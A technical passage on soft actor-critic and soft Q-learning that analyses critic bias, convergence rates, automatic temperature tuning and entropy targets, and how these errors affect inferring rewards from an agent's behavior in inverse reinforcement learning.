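The target network, an older copy of the critic that supplies the value of the next state, introduces a different bias. Values usually rise as the agent improves, and while they rise, the older copy gives targets that are too low. The shortfall is largest for actions that the agent has only just found to be valuable, so the lag favors actions that the critic already rated highly. This bias disappears if training converges, because the copy then catches up with the critic.

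SAC's single-sample targets also add noise. The squared loss averages over many of them, so the noise doesn't favor any particular action, but with a constant learning rate some of it stays in the critic. If two equally good actions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14. At α = 0.2, an error of that size turns a 50–50 choice into 67–33. Either action could gain, but in both cases the policy is more deterministic than it should be.

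### States and actions with little data

The critic minimizes its average error over the replay buffer, so states and actions that rarely appear there barely affect what it learns. The errors that remain are more likely to be underestimates. Suppose the soft-optimal policy takes some action 30% of the time at α = 0.2. If the critic overvalues the action by 1, the agent takes it 98% of the time and soon gathers the data to correct the error. If the critic undervalues it by 1, the agent takes it 0.3% of the time, and the correction could take hundreds of times longer.

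Mei and colleagues describe an extreme case of poor coverage, an MDP in which no action changes the state, so the agent stays where it starts. If training never starts in a particular state, the gradient for the policy there is exactly zero, and the policy for that state never changes from its initial form, even if the agent becomes perfect in every other state. A neural network policy does change in unvisited states, but only as a side effect of updates for other states.

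An agent's ordinary behavior mostly covers states with plenty of training data. If an observer puts the agent in unfamiliar situations to tell apart rewards that predict the same ordinary behavior, the observer will be relying on choices made where the critic is least reliable.

### How much training is enough?

Some of the critic's error comes from stopping training too early. With an exact table of values, each sweep of soft Q-iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing that error from 100 to 0.1 can take about 687 sweeps at γ = 0.99.

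At α = 0.2, an error of 0.1 can make a probability wrong by a factor of up to 2.7. Keeping the same limit at α = 0.02 requires an error of 0.01, which takes another 229 sweeps. So for an exact table, a lower temperature requires only a little more training.

Stopping training too early systematically makes an agent look shortsighted. If the table starts at zero, then after k sweeps it reflects only the next k rewards, and later rewards have no influence on the agent's choices.

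Soft Q-learning with a neural network only approximates these sweeps. Schulman and colleagues describe each interval between updates of the target network as roughly one sweep. If the program updates the target network every 1,000 gradient steps, 687 sweeps take about 687,000 steps, and many training runs are much longer than that.

The approximation error is a more serious obstacle. If each sweep introduces a new error of up to ε, the largest error after a sweep is at most γ times the previous one plus ε. This bound settles at ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ = 0.99. An error of 0.01 per sweep could therefore grow to 1, which at α = 0.2 can make probabilities wrong by a factor of 22,000. This is a worst case, since errors in different states often partly cancel, but further sweeps would not remove the error that remains.

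### Convergence rates for policy gradients and actor-critic methods

Actor-critic methods change the policy in small gradient steps. Mei and colleagues analyze the simplest version, with a separate adjustable preference for each action in each state and an exact gradient at every step. Without an entropy bonus, the shortfall in return after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and they prove that the method can't converge faster. With the bonus, the shortfall in soft return shrinks exponentially, so by the soft-return identity the average reverse KL divergence from the soft-optimal policy does too.

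Exponential convergence can still be slow. The gradient for each action is proportional to its probability, so the policy learns the correct probabilities of rare actions last. In the one-state case, with the largest step size that the proof allows, the error is guaranteed to shrink at each step by a fraction equal to the probability of the least likely action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the soft-optimal policy at α = 0.2 takes the worse one 0.67% of the time, so near the end of training the proof guarantees a tenfold reduction in error about every 340 steps. At α = 0.1 the probability is 0.0045%, and a tenfold reduction can take 51,000 steps. Halving the temperature therefore multiplies the guaranteed number of steps by about 150, whereas it would add only about 70 sweeps to soft Q-iteration.

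The initial policy can matter even more. Mei and colleagues give an example with no entropy bonus and three actions worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1. If the initial policy takes them with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it gets close to the best policy within 100 steps. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the policy first moves toward the second action and takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from it. For most of that time, an observer would conclude that the agent valued the second action most.

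These results assume that the agent has the exact values of its current policy. *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche, 2021) studies a version of SAC that learns them from sampled experience. It stores its values and policy in tables, and its temperature falls over time. The critic's learning rate has to stay well above the actor's because the values the critic is learning change with both the policy and the temperature.

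With the learning rates used in their experiments, their bound on the critic's mean squared error falls roughly as 1/√t. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in the typical (root-mean-square) error would therefore take about 10,000 times as many steps. They also prove that the actor's gradient approaches zero, but their proof that the policy becomes optimal requires a further condition on how quickly its smallest action probability falls.

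Zhang and colleagues also explain why the convergence proof for soft policy iteration doesn't apply to SAC. Soft policy iteration completes each evaluation and each improvement before starting the next, while SAC takes only a few gradient steps on each. At the time, they considered the convergence of SAC at a fixed temperature an open problem.

Their experiments show that learning can be slow even with tables. They used a chain of states in which one action moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode early for a smaller reward. On chains of eight and nine states, a related actor-critic method that penalizes policies for deviating from uniform randomness was still not close to the best policy after 2 million steps.

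Several assumptions behind these results don't hold for deep networks. Updating a network changes its values in many states at once, whereas changing one entry in a table doesn't change the others. Mei and colleagues assume that training has some chance of starting in every state. Zhang and colleagues drop that condition but assume that the policy collecting the data keeps visiting every state and trying every action. A robot with continuous states will never visit most of them. A network may still learn faster than these rates suggest, because experience in one state can improve its values in similar ones.

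### What a partly trained SQL agent is

With discrete actions, soft Q-learning computes its policy directly from the critic, so its actor–critic gap is zero throughout training. A partly trained agent follows an exact Boltzmann policy for inaccurate Q-values.

The original ten-action example shows that an agent can match its own critic and still be far from the soft-optimal policy. Suppose α is 0.2, there is no discount, and all Q-values start at zero. The agent at first picks L 50% of the time. After one exact sweep, L has its correct value of 1, but R has only the entropy bonus of 0.46 from the ten later actions, because their rewards have not yet reached it. The agent now picks L 94% of the time. After the second sweep, R is worth 1.26, and the agent picks L 21% of the time, as the soft-optimal policy does. Comparing the agent's log-odds with its critic gives a temperature of exactly 0.2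 after either sweep, so this check would not reveal that the agent was only half trained after the first.

The half-trained agent is even soft-optimal, but for a different reward. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

r′(s,a) = Q_θ(s,a) − γ E[ V_θ(s′) ]

and the critic's values solve the equation exactly for this reward. After the first sweep, r′ is 1 for L, −0.8 for R and 0.8 for each of the ten later actions. The agent behaves just like a fully trained one that has to pay 0.8 to take R. Its behavior alone could not tell an observer which of the two it was.

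Schulman and colleagues work out what further training does to such an agent. They split the critic's value into two parts,

Q_θ(s,a) = V_θ(s) + α log π_θ(a|s)

where V_θ sets the overall level in a state and α log π_θ contains the differences between actions. They then substitute this into SQL's squared loss, on the assumption that the agent collects its data with its current policy. The gradient of the loss separates into α times a policy gradient, which raises the soft return, and the gradient of the squared error in V_θ. SQL can therefore improve its policy in the same way as a policy-gradient method while its values are still far off. Schulman and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation of why Q-learning methods can work well even though their estimated values are very inaccurate. With a replay buffer the equivalence is no longer exact, because older policies collected some of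 the data.

The formula also helps explain why the differences between actions are hard to learn. It weights the error in the level by 1/α relative to the policy gradient. In their Atari experiments α was 0.01, which gives a weight of 100, whereas A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, works well with a weight of 0.5. The larger weight made learning unstable for both methods, so they rescaled the gradients to match the usual setting. Without such a change, SQL at a low temperature mostly learns how good each state is, and learns only slowly how the actions in that state compare.

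### Do better critics bring agents closer to the target?

Kleuker and colleagues tested whether SAC improves when it learns its values differently. They kept the actor's objective the same and compared six alternative critics with SAC's usual one on 14 tasks, half with discrete actions and half with continuous. For each method and task, they tried about 64 random combinations of settings, such as learning rates and discount factors. This took roughly 27,000 training runs, including those for SAC and two other baselines.

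Two of the alternatives learn soft advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The other four use multi-step targets. SAC's usual target adds one observed reward to the critic's estimate of everything that follows. A multi-step target adds up several observed rewards and entropy bonuses before adding the critic's estimate, so it relies less on the critic. A λ-return averages targets of different lengths, and a larger λ gives more weight to the longer ones. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) applies the same idea to advantages.

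| What the critic learns | Target | Data | Return on continuous tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft advantages | One step | Replay buffer | Lower peak than SAC |
| Advantages and state values together | One step | Replay buffer | Similar peak to SAC, more sensitive to settings |
| Soft Q-values | λ-return | Current policy only | More good settings than SAC |
| Soft Q-values | λ-return | Replay buffer | Highest peak and most good settings |
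| Soft state values | GAE | Current policy only | Much lower peak than with a replay buffer |
| Soft state values | GAE | Replay buffer | Second-highest peak |

The λ-return critic with a replay buffer reached the highest peak on five of the seven continuous tasks. No alternative improved on SAC on the discrete tasks, and the two without a replay buffer did clearly worse. Neither a larger λ nor longer targets helped within the ranges tested. The best critic also used larger batches and a different update schedule from SAC, so Kleuker and colleagues attribute its performance to the combination of these changes rather than to the multi-step targets alone.

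SAC's actor only needs the differences between action values, which can be small. A critic that learns soft advantages learns these differences directly, so it doesn't have to represent a large common value. Learning soft advantages didn't raise returns, so Kleuker and colleagues conclude that fitting the level of the values is not what limits SAC's critic in their setting.

That is a fair conclusion about returns, but it is weak evidence that SAC's critic gets the differences right. The first advantage critic learned from targets that contained estimated values of two states, and errors in those estimates can be as large as the differences. Its value network also learned from actions in the replay buffer, so it partly estimated the value of older policies. The second could divide its Q-values between advantages and state values in any way. Both used one critic, whereas SAC uses two.

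The study measured only return, which could rise because of more accurate values, better exploration, or larger batches. The returns also don't give a lower bound on the distance from the soft-optimal policy, because they leave out the entropy bonus and each run tuned its own temperature.

The most successful critic shows how an agent could earn higher returns without matching the Boltzmann policy more closely. Older versions of the agent chose the later actions in the stored sequences, so the critic's targets partly reflect how those versions behaved. Kleuker and colleagues deliberately left this bias uncorrected, and returns still rose. But if the bias lowered one action's value by 0.2 relative to another's, the odds of choosing it over the other would fall by a factor of 2.7 at α = 0.2, perhaps without noticeably affecting the return.

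In the GAE versions, the temperature α in the training code is misleading. Before each actor update, the program divides the advantages by their standard deviation in the batch but leaves α unchanged. If the standard deviation is 5, training pushes the actor toward a temperature of 5α in the original units of reward, so an observer who read α from the code would be wrong by a factor of five, even for a perfectly trained agent.

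On the smaller tasks, researchers could compare the agents with a nearly exact solution. In MountainCar, for example, the state is a position and a velocity, and the agent has three actions, so soft Q-iteration on a fine grid could closely approximate the soft-optimal policy at each trained agent's final temperature.

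## The temperature: automatic tuning and annealing

The calculations so far have treated the temperature α as a known constant, but most SAC agents adjust it during training, alongside the actor and the critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this automatic tuning as the usual form of modern SAC. The tuning does no harm if α settles before training ends, because the agent can then approach the soft-optimal policy for the final α. But α doesn't always settle, and an observer who assumes the wrong value will misinterpret even a well-trained agent's behavior.

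### Where the tuning rule comes from

Haarnoja and colleagues introduced automatic tuning because the best temperature depends on the size of the rewards, which differs between tasks and changes during training as the agent improves. They choose the amount of randomness, measured by entropy, instead of the temperature. The agent maximizes expected reward while keeping its average entropy at or above a target, H̄.

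In a single state with fixed values Q(a), the problem is to maximize Σ p(a)Q(a) subject to H(p) ≥ H̄. The standard method is to attach a price α ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier, to the constraint and maximize

Σ p(a)Q(a) + α( H(p) − H̄ )

For any given α, the one-state identity shows that the best p is the Boltzmann policy at temperature α. Substituting it leaves a function of α alone:

g(α) = α log Σ exp( Q(a)/α ) − α H̄

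The right temperature α minimizes g. The slope of g at α is the entropy of the Boltzmann policy at that temperature minus the target entropy H̄, so gradient descent lowers α when the policy's entropy is above the target and raises α when it is below.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0 and the target entropy is 0.5 nats. A policy has that entropy when it takes the better action 80% of the time. The log-odds are then log 4, so α settles at 1/log 4, or 0.72.

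In training, SAC minimizes the average of

−α ( log π(a|s) + H̄ )

over stored states and the actor's own actions, changing only α. Since the average of −log π is the entropy, the slope is the same as before. In theory the program should find the best policy for the current α before each change to α. SAC instead takes one gradient step on the critic, the actor and α in turn. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that such shortcuts provably converge only under convexity assumptions, which neural networks don't satisfy, but they found that the method worked in practice.

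### The temperature depends on the scale of the rewards

If the designer doubles every reward in the two-action example, the agent still takes the better action 80% of the time, and α settles at 1.44 instead of 0.72. The same holds in tasks with many steps, because doubling both the rewards and α leaves the soft-optimal policy unchanged. With a fixed target entropy, the behavior of a fully trained agent therefore contains no information about the overall scale of its rewards, which affects only α.

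Training thus sets the temperature, as it does the network's weights. An observer has to read it from the final saved model or estimate it, since the value in the configuration file is only a starting point. Kleuker and colleagues, for example, start α at 0.2. *MINT* (2026) reports a tuned α that settled between 0.06 and 0.10 in an experiment where a cart must swing up a pole for rare rewards. An observer who assumed 0.2 for such an agent would overestimate α by a factor of two to three.

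### How random is the default target?

For continuous actions, Haarnoja and colleagues set the target to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for the simulated half-cheetah. That is −1 nat per dimension. A Gaussian with standard deviation σ has entropy

½ log(2πe) + log σ = 1.42 + log σ

which equals −1 when σ is 0.089. So if the average action is near the middle of its range, where squashing changes little, the default asks for a standard deviation of about 0.09 in a range from −1 to 1. Choosing evenly within an interval that covers 18% of the range would be equally random.

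Near the action limits, squashing compresses the actions and lowers their entropy, so the Gaussian has to be wider to meet the same target. A Gaussian with a mean of 1.5, which corresponds to an action of about 0.9, needs a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Some recent methods specify the standard deviation directly. *SCQ* (2026) derives its target for a modified entropy measure from a standard deviation of 0.1 before squashing, which is close to the value the default implies. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) replaces the entropy target with a target standard deviation, which it describes as easier to interpret and more consistent across tasks.

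When the critic's values are quadratic in the action with curvature k, the Boltzmann policy's variance is α/k. To meet the default entropy target, α must equal 0.0079k. With the curvature of 20 from the earlier examples, α settles at 0.16. In a more demanding task with a curvature of 2,000, it settles at 16, but the agent's actions vary just as much.

### One temperature for all states

The target applies to the policy's average entropy, so entropy can vary between states. Haarnoja and colleagues chose this so that the agent would explore where the best action is unclear and act almost deterministically where one action is clearly better, as a Boltzmann policy with a single α does.

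Their derivation, however, requires the agent to meet the target separately at every time step. They solve the problem backward from the last step, and each step gets its own temperature. Suppose an agent makes two unrelated choices in a row, and the better action is worth 1 more than the other in the first choice and 0.1 more in the second. With a target of 0.5 nats at each step, the temperatures are 0.72 and 0.072, and the agent takes the better action 80% of the time in both choices. No single temperature fits this behavior, and an observer who assumed one would conclude that the two choices matter equally.

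In practice, SAC uses one α for all steps. If the entropies of the two choices only have to average 0.5 nats, α settles at 0.44, and the agent takes the better action 91% of the time in the first choice and 56% in the second. This approximation helps the observer, because the resulting policy is an ordinary Boltzmann policy.

A single α is also the exact multiplier if the constraint is instead a lower limit on the discounted sum of entropies over a whole run, as in *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021). Multiplying that sum by α and adding it to the discounted rewards gives the soft objective J, apart from a constant. So if the agent solves this problem exactly with a positive α, it is soft-optimal for that α.

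The tuning loss averages over the replay buffer, which contains states that older policies visited. Suppose half of the stored states come from early exploration, where the current policy has an entropy of 1 nat, and the other half are states it now visits, where its entropy is almost 0. The average meets a target of 0.5 nats, but the agent's current behavior is almost deterministic. The policy can still be soft-optimal for its final α, but an observer can't recover α by assuming that the observed behavior has the target entropy.

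### Targets that are too high or too low

If no policy can reach the target entropy, α grows without limit. This can happen with discrete actions as well as with the very narrow action range that Mohammadpour and colleagues describe. *DSAC-C* (Neo and Chen, 2023) gives the constraint for discrete SAC with the entropy of a uniform policy as the minimum, which only a uniform policy satisfies. A Boltzmann policy has lower entropy at every finite temperature unless all the actions have equal values, so exact tuning would keep raising α.

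The usual target for discrete actions is only slightly lower. *Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) adapted SAC to discrete actions, and both Xu and colleagues and *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2022) report that it used a target of 98% of the maximum entropy. An agent that met this target in every state could take its preferred action at most about 58% of the time with two actions, and 21% of the time with the nine actions in the Atari game MsPacman. Xu and colleagues argue that in most environments no good policy is this random. An agent that reaches the target can still be soft-optimal, but for a temperature so high that reward hardly affects its behavior.

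Too low a target has the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues trained discrete SAC on MsPacman with a target of 1% of the maximum entropy, or 0.022 nats. The policy's entropy leveled off near 0.1 nats, above the target, so the tuning rule kept lowering α exponentially. They explain that some of the game's actions have nearly the same effect, so the agent has no reason to prefer one. The entropy would average about 0.1 nats if the agent had two equally good actions in about 14% of states and a single clear choice in the rest. In BattleZone, another Atari game, the entropy could fall almost to zero, and α didn't collapse.

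As α approaches zero, the entropy bonus disappears and the actor learns to be deterministic. Xu and colleagues warn that this can happen before the critic is accurate. The actor's outputs then become so extreme that they are hard to reverse with later training, so the agent may keep taking an action to which its critic no longer assigns the highest value.

A lack of rewards may cause a similar collapse. *MINT* reports that α fell early in training on a version of Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, before the agent had received any reward. The paper does not isolate the cause. One plausible explanation is that without rewards the critic assigns similar values to all actions, so the policy's entropy stays above the target and the tuning rule keeps reducing α.

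### Schedules for the target entropy

Xu and colleagues proposed lowering the target entropy during training instead of looking for one good constant. Their method, TES-SAC, starts the target at the maximum entropy. Whenever the policy's average entropy is close to the target and has stopped fluctuating, TES-SAC multiplies the target by a constant factor below one.

TES-SAC was compared with constant entropy targets of 98%, 50% and 1% of the maximum in 24 environments, mostly Atari games, with three runs per environment. It did best in eight environments, more than any single constant did, and about as well as the best constant in several others, including MsPacman. This is moderate evidence that scheduling the target reduces the need for tuning. The best constant varied between environments, which shows that the right amount of randomness depends strongly on the task.

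On MsPacman, they also tried lowering the target at fixed times, whether or not the policy had reached it. The agent did much worse, and α became extremely high early in training.

Kleuker and colleagues use a simpler schedule in their 2026 experiments. For continuous actions, the target entropy falls steadily from −1 to −1.9 nats per dimension over the run, which corresponds to a standard deviation falling from 0.089 to 0.036. If the curvature of the critic's values stays the same, α falls about sixfold. For discrete actions, the target falls from 89% to 8.9% of the maximum entropy. If one of four actions is best and the other three are equally good, the agent takes the best one about 51% of the time at the first target and 98% at the last.

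No single temperature describes the whole history of an agent trained this way, and the agent's target is still falling when training stops. The final α describes the final policy well only if the actor and critic have adjusted to it.

### How far a change in temperature moves the values

The critic has to keep up because soft Q-values include future entropy bonuses, each multiplied by α. Suppose α rises by d. For any fixed policy, the soft Q-value of an action rises by d times the discounted entropy from the next step onward. With |A| actions, the entropy at each step lies between 0 and log |A|, so the increase is at most

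d ( γ + γ² + γ³ + … ) log |A| = d γ log |A| / (1 − γ)

This limit holds for every policy, including the best one, so a fall in α lowers the optimal values by at most that much. For d = 0.01, four actions and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.37.

If all the values in a state change by the same amount, the policy doesn't change. The error is largest when one action leads to a long future of random choices and the other leads to no further choices. If the critic's values are out of date by the full 1.37, the odds between these actions are wrong by a factor of about 950 at α = 0.2. Most choices are between actions whose futures have much more similar entropy, so the error is far smaller.

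With continuous actions, entropy can be negative, and the entropy bonus then becomes a penalty. If a half-cheetah agent stays at its target entropy of −6 nats per step, its value rises by about 5.9 when the temperature α falls by 0.01. Most of this increase is a uniform shift in the values, but the critic still has to learn it.

The ten-action example shows how outdated bonuses can distort the policy. At α = 0.2, action R has a value of 1.26 and L has a value of 1. If the program suddenly lowers α to 0.05, the correct value of R falls to 0.92, and the soft-optimal policy picks L 85% of the time. But until the critic learns the new value, its Boltzmann policy divides the old difference of 0.26 by the new temperature. The agent temporarily becomes much more certain of R when it should be shifting toward L, and picks L only 0.5% of the time.

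### When the policy lags behind its temperature

An entropy bonus k time steps ahead reaches the critic through about k rounds of target network updates, so it still reflects the temperature from about k rounds ago. At γ = 0.99 and with similar entropy at every time step, the discounted average delay is about 100 rounds. In the standard settings of Haarnoja and colleagues, the target network moves 0.5% of the way toward the critic at each gradient step, so one round takes about 200 gradient steps. The entropy bonuses in the critic are therefore about 20,000 gradient steps out of date on average, even if the critic fits its targets quickly.

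Whether this matters depends on how fast α changes. If α falls sixfold at an even rate over a million steps, it changes by less than 4% in 20,000 steps, so the error is small. But automatic tuning can change α much faster. Implementations adjust log α, as Mohammadpour and colleagues note, and the standard learning rate is 0.0003. If the entropy stays on the same side of the target, α can change tenfold in roughly 10,000 steps, long before the critic has adjusted.

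SAC's actor adds a further delay because it needs many gradient steps to adjust to a new α. In SQL with discrete actions, the policy is computed directly from the critic and α, so it changes as soon as α does. When Xu and colleagues tried target-entropy scheduling with SQL on the Atari game Seaquest, the agent's score fell to zero after the target dropped. They attribute this to the sudden change in the policy, which also changes what the critic has to learn. Outdated entropy bonuses may have contributed.

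For this reason they prefer SAC's separate actor, whose slow response keeps training stable. But the slow response also means that an observer sees a policy that still reflects an earlier temperature. After α falls, the agent is more random than its nominal temperature implies until the actor catches up. SQL's policy always has the right temperature relative to its own critic, but the critic's values may be badly out of date.

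A researcher can remove most of this lag by freezing α late in training and then continuing to train for several times the critic's delay. Another option is to fix α from the start. Haarnoja and colleagues tested a version of SAC with a fixed temperature chosen separately for each benchmark, and it also performed well.

Even without lag, annealing to a low temperature makes a close match harder, because the 2e/α bound on the error in log-probabilities grows as α falls. A low temperature also leaves less evidence in the behavior. If two actions differ in value by 0.2, an agent at α = 0.2 takes the worse one 27% of the time. At α = 0.02 it does so about once in 22,000 choices, so a typical recording would show only which action the agent prefers.

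### Separate critics for reward and entropy

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, address the problem of outdated bonuses directly. Their algorithm, DSAC-E, has one critic Q_r for future rewards and another, Q_e, for future entropy. Neither critic's training target contains α. The actor combines them as

Q_r(s,a) + α Q_e(s,a)

so a change in α takes effect immediately, without any relearning. In the ten-action example, Q_r for action R is 0.8 and Q_e is log 10, or 2.30. When α drops from 0.2 to 0.05, the combined value drops at once from 1.26 to 0.92, which is correct.

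The new value is generally only approximate, because both critics still describe the policy that the agent followed at the old temperature. The approximation is very good for small changes in α. If the agent was soft-optimal before the change, the derivative of the true soft Q-function with respect to α is exactly Q_e, so the remaining error is proportional to the square of the change in α.

Zhan and colleagues also replace the single-step entropy target with a budget for total discounted entropy. The usual loss constrains only the average entropy across states, so they overstate the problem when they argue that ordinary tuning demands the same entropy in every state. But their constraint has a theoretical advantage for an observer, because a single α is its exact Lagrange multiplier.

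DSAC-E builds on DSAC-T, a refined version of the distributional SAC of Duan and colleagues. Each algorithm had five training runs of 1.5 million steps, and the table gives the average of the best evaluation scores from the last tenth of each run.

| Robot | SAC | DSAC-T | DSAC-E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoid | 9,336 | 10,829 | 12,542 |
| Ant | 6,427 | 7,086 | 8,640 |
| Walker2d | 6,201 | 6,424 | 7,780 |
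| Hopper | 2,483 | 3,660 | 3,901 |
| HalfCheetah | 16,573 | 17,025 | 17,904 |
| Swimmer | 140.4 | 137.6 | 149.3 |
| Reacher | −3.1 | −3.1 | −2.9 |

On an eighth task, balancing a double pendulum, all three scored 9,360.

Separating the critics probably accounts for only a small part of the gains. On Humanoid, Zhan and colleagues added their changes to DSAC-T one at a time. Making the entropy target 20 times more negative raised the score by 626, separating the critics added another 331, and the budget for total entropy added 756. With five runs each, the gain of 331 is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

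The lower target matters more to an observer. On Humanoid and Walker2d, DSAC-E's entropy budget corresponds to an average of −20 nats per action dimension. An unsquashed Gaussian would need a standard deviation of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to reach that. An actor could also reach very low entropy by pushing its actions to their limits, where squashing makes them almost identical. An agent that met the budget either way would be practically deterministic. If it couldn't meet the budget, the tuning rule would push α toward zero. DSAC-E's higher returns on these robots are therefore not evidence that it more closely matches a Boltzmann policy that an observer could use.

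### Different temperatures for the actor and the critic

Some algorithms deliberately use two temperatures. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) measures the agent's performance in periods of 100 steps. If performance has not improved since the previous period, the program pauses the tuning of α and trains the actor with a different, constant temperature to encourage exploration. The actor's temperature can then differ from the one used for the critic's entropy bonuses, so the tuned α in a model saved during a pause is the wrong temperature for the actor.

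*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to the optimal policy as the temperature approaches zero. With a single temperature, the policy may not converge, and even if it does, its limit generally differs from the desired one, which is defined through a reference policy. The paper therefore uses two temperatures, σ to compute the values and τ to choose actions, and proves that the policy converges to the desired limit if σ shrinks faster than τ, so that σ/τ approaches zero.

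If L is also worth 0.8 in the ten-action example, every path gives the same reward. With a single temperature, the soft-optimal policy then picks L one time in eleven, however low the temperature. With separate temperatures, the odds of R against L are 10^(σ/τ). At τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the agent picks L 44% of the time, and that share approaches 50% as σ/τ approaches zero.

Jhaveri and colleagues note that such a policy is not soft-optimal at temperature τ. It is, however, close to the hard-Boltzmann policy that much of the IRL literature assumes. Soft Q-values at temperature σ exceed hard Q-values by at most σγ log |A|/(1 − γ), by the same argument as for a change in α. Dividing by τ bounds the error in the log-odds, and this bound vanishes as σ/τ approaches zero. When the two temperatures are equal, the bound is the same however low they are, so annealing an ordinary SAC or SQL agent need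 not bring its odds closer to those of the hard-Boltzmann policy.

### Estimating the temperature from recordings

When the final α is unavailable or unreliable, the observer can estimate an effective temperature by comparing the log-odds of actions with the differences in their values, as described earlier. The recorded actions should all come from one fixed version of the agent. A replay buffer holds up to a million recorded actions, but it doesn't meet this requirement because many versions of the policy chose them, often at different temperatures.

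Mixing data from Boltzmann policies with different temperatures produces behavior that no single temperature fits. Suppose half the data comes from an agent at α = 1 and half from the same agent at α = 0.1, and each choice ends the episode. When the better action is worth 1 more than the other, the agent chooses it 87% of the time in the mixed data, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.54. When it is worth 0.2 more, the agent chooses it 72% of the time, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.22.

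### Running the agent on its mean action

In their benchmark comparisons, Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC using its mean action but kept SQL stochastic. Recordings from the two evaluations need different models, even though both algorithms aim at the same policy.

No finite temperature fits an agent that always takes its best action. Suppose it chooses between actions worth 1 and 0.8 a hundred times and takes the better one every time. The likelihood of this record is

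( 1 + exp(−0.2β) )⁻¹⁰⁰

which keeps rising toward 1 as β increases. Maximum-likelihood estimation would push β to infinity, whatever α was in training.

With continuous actions, the estimate can be finite but reflect the actor's error in locating the peak of the values rather than the randomness of its policy. Suppose the values are quadratic with curvature k, and the agent's mean action misses the peak by x. The likelihood is then highest at a temperature of kx². With k = 20 and x = 0.02, this is 0.008, although an agent with the default target entropy would have trained at about 0.16.

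Such an agent may also fail to maximize reward. It learned during training to prefer actions that leave room for later randomness, and removing the randomness afterwards doesn't change those preferences. In the original ten-action example at α = 0.2, the soft-optimal policy picks R 79% of the time. An agent that always takes the most probable action therefore picks R every time and earns 0.8, although L would have earned it 1. An observer who assumed reward maximization would wrongly conclude that R leads to the larger reward.

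## How errors in the policy become errors in the inferred reward

Every policy that gives every action nonzero probability is soft-optimal for some reward. An observer who assumes soft optimality can therefore always find a reward that fits, even if a restricted actor or an inaccurate critic has kept the agent's policy far from the soft-optimal one for its training reward. The harm from this mistaken assumption depends on how far the fitted reward is from the training reward.

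### From a policy back to a reward

The soft-optimal policy satisfies π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α), and Q(s,a) is r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]. Taking the logarithm and solving for the reward gives

r(s,a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

The behavior determines the first term, but not V. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that V can be any function of the state. For any V, defining r by the formula and adding γE[V(s′)] to both sides gives r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)] = α log π(a|s) + V(s). Dividing the right-hand side by α, exponentiating and summing over actions gives exp(V(s)/α), because the probabilities sum to one. So V solves the soft Bellman equations for r. Those equations have only one solution, so V is the soft value of r, and π is the soft-optimal policy for r.

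Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The four probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy has only 300 independent numbers. The remaining 100 unknowns correspond to the values of V, one for each state.

In the original ten-action example, the soft-optimal agent picks L 21% of the time at α = 0.2. Setting V to zero everywhere gives rewards of −0.31 for L, −0.05 for R and −0.46 for each of the ten later actions, whereas the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0.8. An episode through R earns −0.51 in total under the inferred rewards, so L is still ahead by 0.2, as it is under the true rewards.

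### What behavior can identify

Two choices of V give rewards that differ by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. There is a second ambiguity if the reward can depend on the next state. For a given action, a reward of 2 or 0 with equal probability has the same expected value as a reward that is always 1, so the agent treats them alike. Researchers call replacing one with the other redistribution over next states.

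Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies by expected return. Skalse and Abate (2023) prove that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant. An observer with the right model and unlimited data can therefore recover the full ranking for both soft-optimal and hard-Boltzmann agents.

This guarantee holds only in the environment where the observer watched the agent. A redistribution of reward that cancels under one set of transition probabilities may not cancel under another, and reward shaping depends on the discount factor. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies once the transitions or the discount factor change.

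Cao and colleagues show that observing two agents with the same reward but different discounts or transitions usually removes the ambiguity, up to an additive constant in the reward. Each agent must be soft-optimal for its own problem, so a trained network moved to a new maze without retraining doesn't qualify as a second agent. The result also assumes that both agents have the same known temperature. If each agent tuned its own temperature α, the observer needs to know the ratio of the two.

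A reward that depends only on the state can also be identifiable. If transitions are deterministic, Cao and colleagues prove that it is identifiable exactly when a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if different actions from the same state lead to them. But an arbitrary policy usually fits no state-only reward, because there are more equations than unknowns. So if the training reward is known to depend only on the state and no such reward fits, the agent can't be soft-optimal for it.

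### A wrong but constant temperature only rescales the reward

Suppose the agent is soft-optimal for r at temperature α, with soft value V, and the observer assumes a temperature of cα. Using cV as the free function in the inversion formula gives

cα log π(a|s) + cV(s) − γ E[ cV(s′) ] = c r(s,a)

If the observer assumes a temperature c times the real one, the true reward r scaled to c r fits the policy, and any other reward that fits differs from c r only by shaping. Assuming twice the real temperature therefore doubles the inferred reward, up to shaping, and leaves the ranking of policies the same. The same is true of the hard-Boltzmann model, because doubling all the rewards doubles every hard Q-value, and halving the inverse temperature β cancels this.

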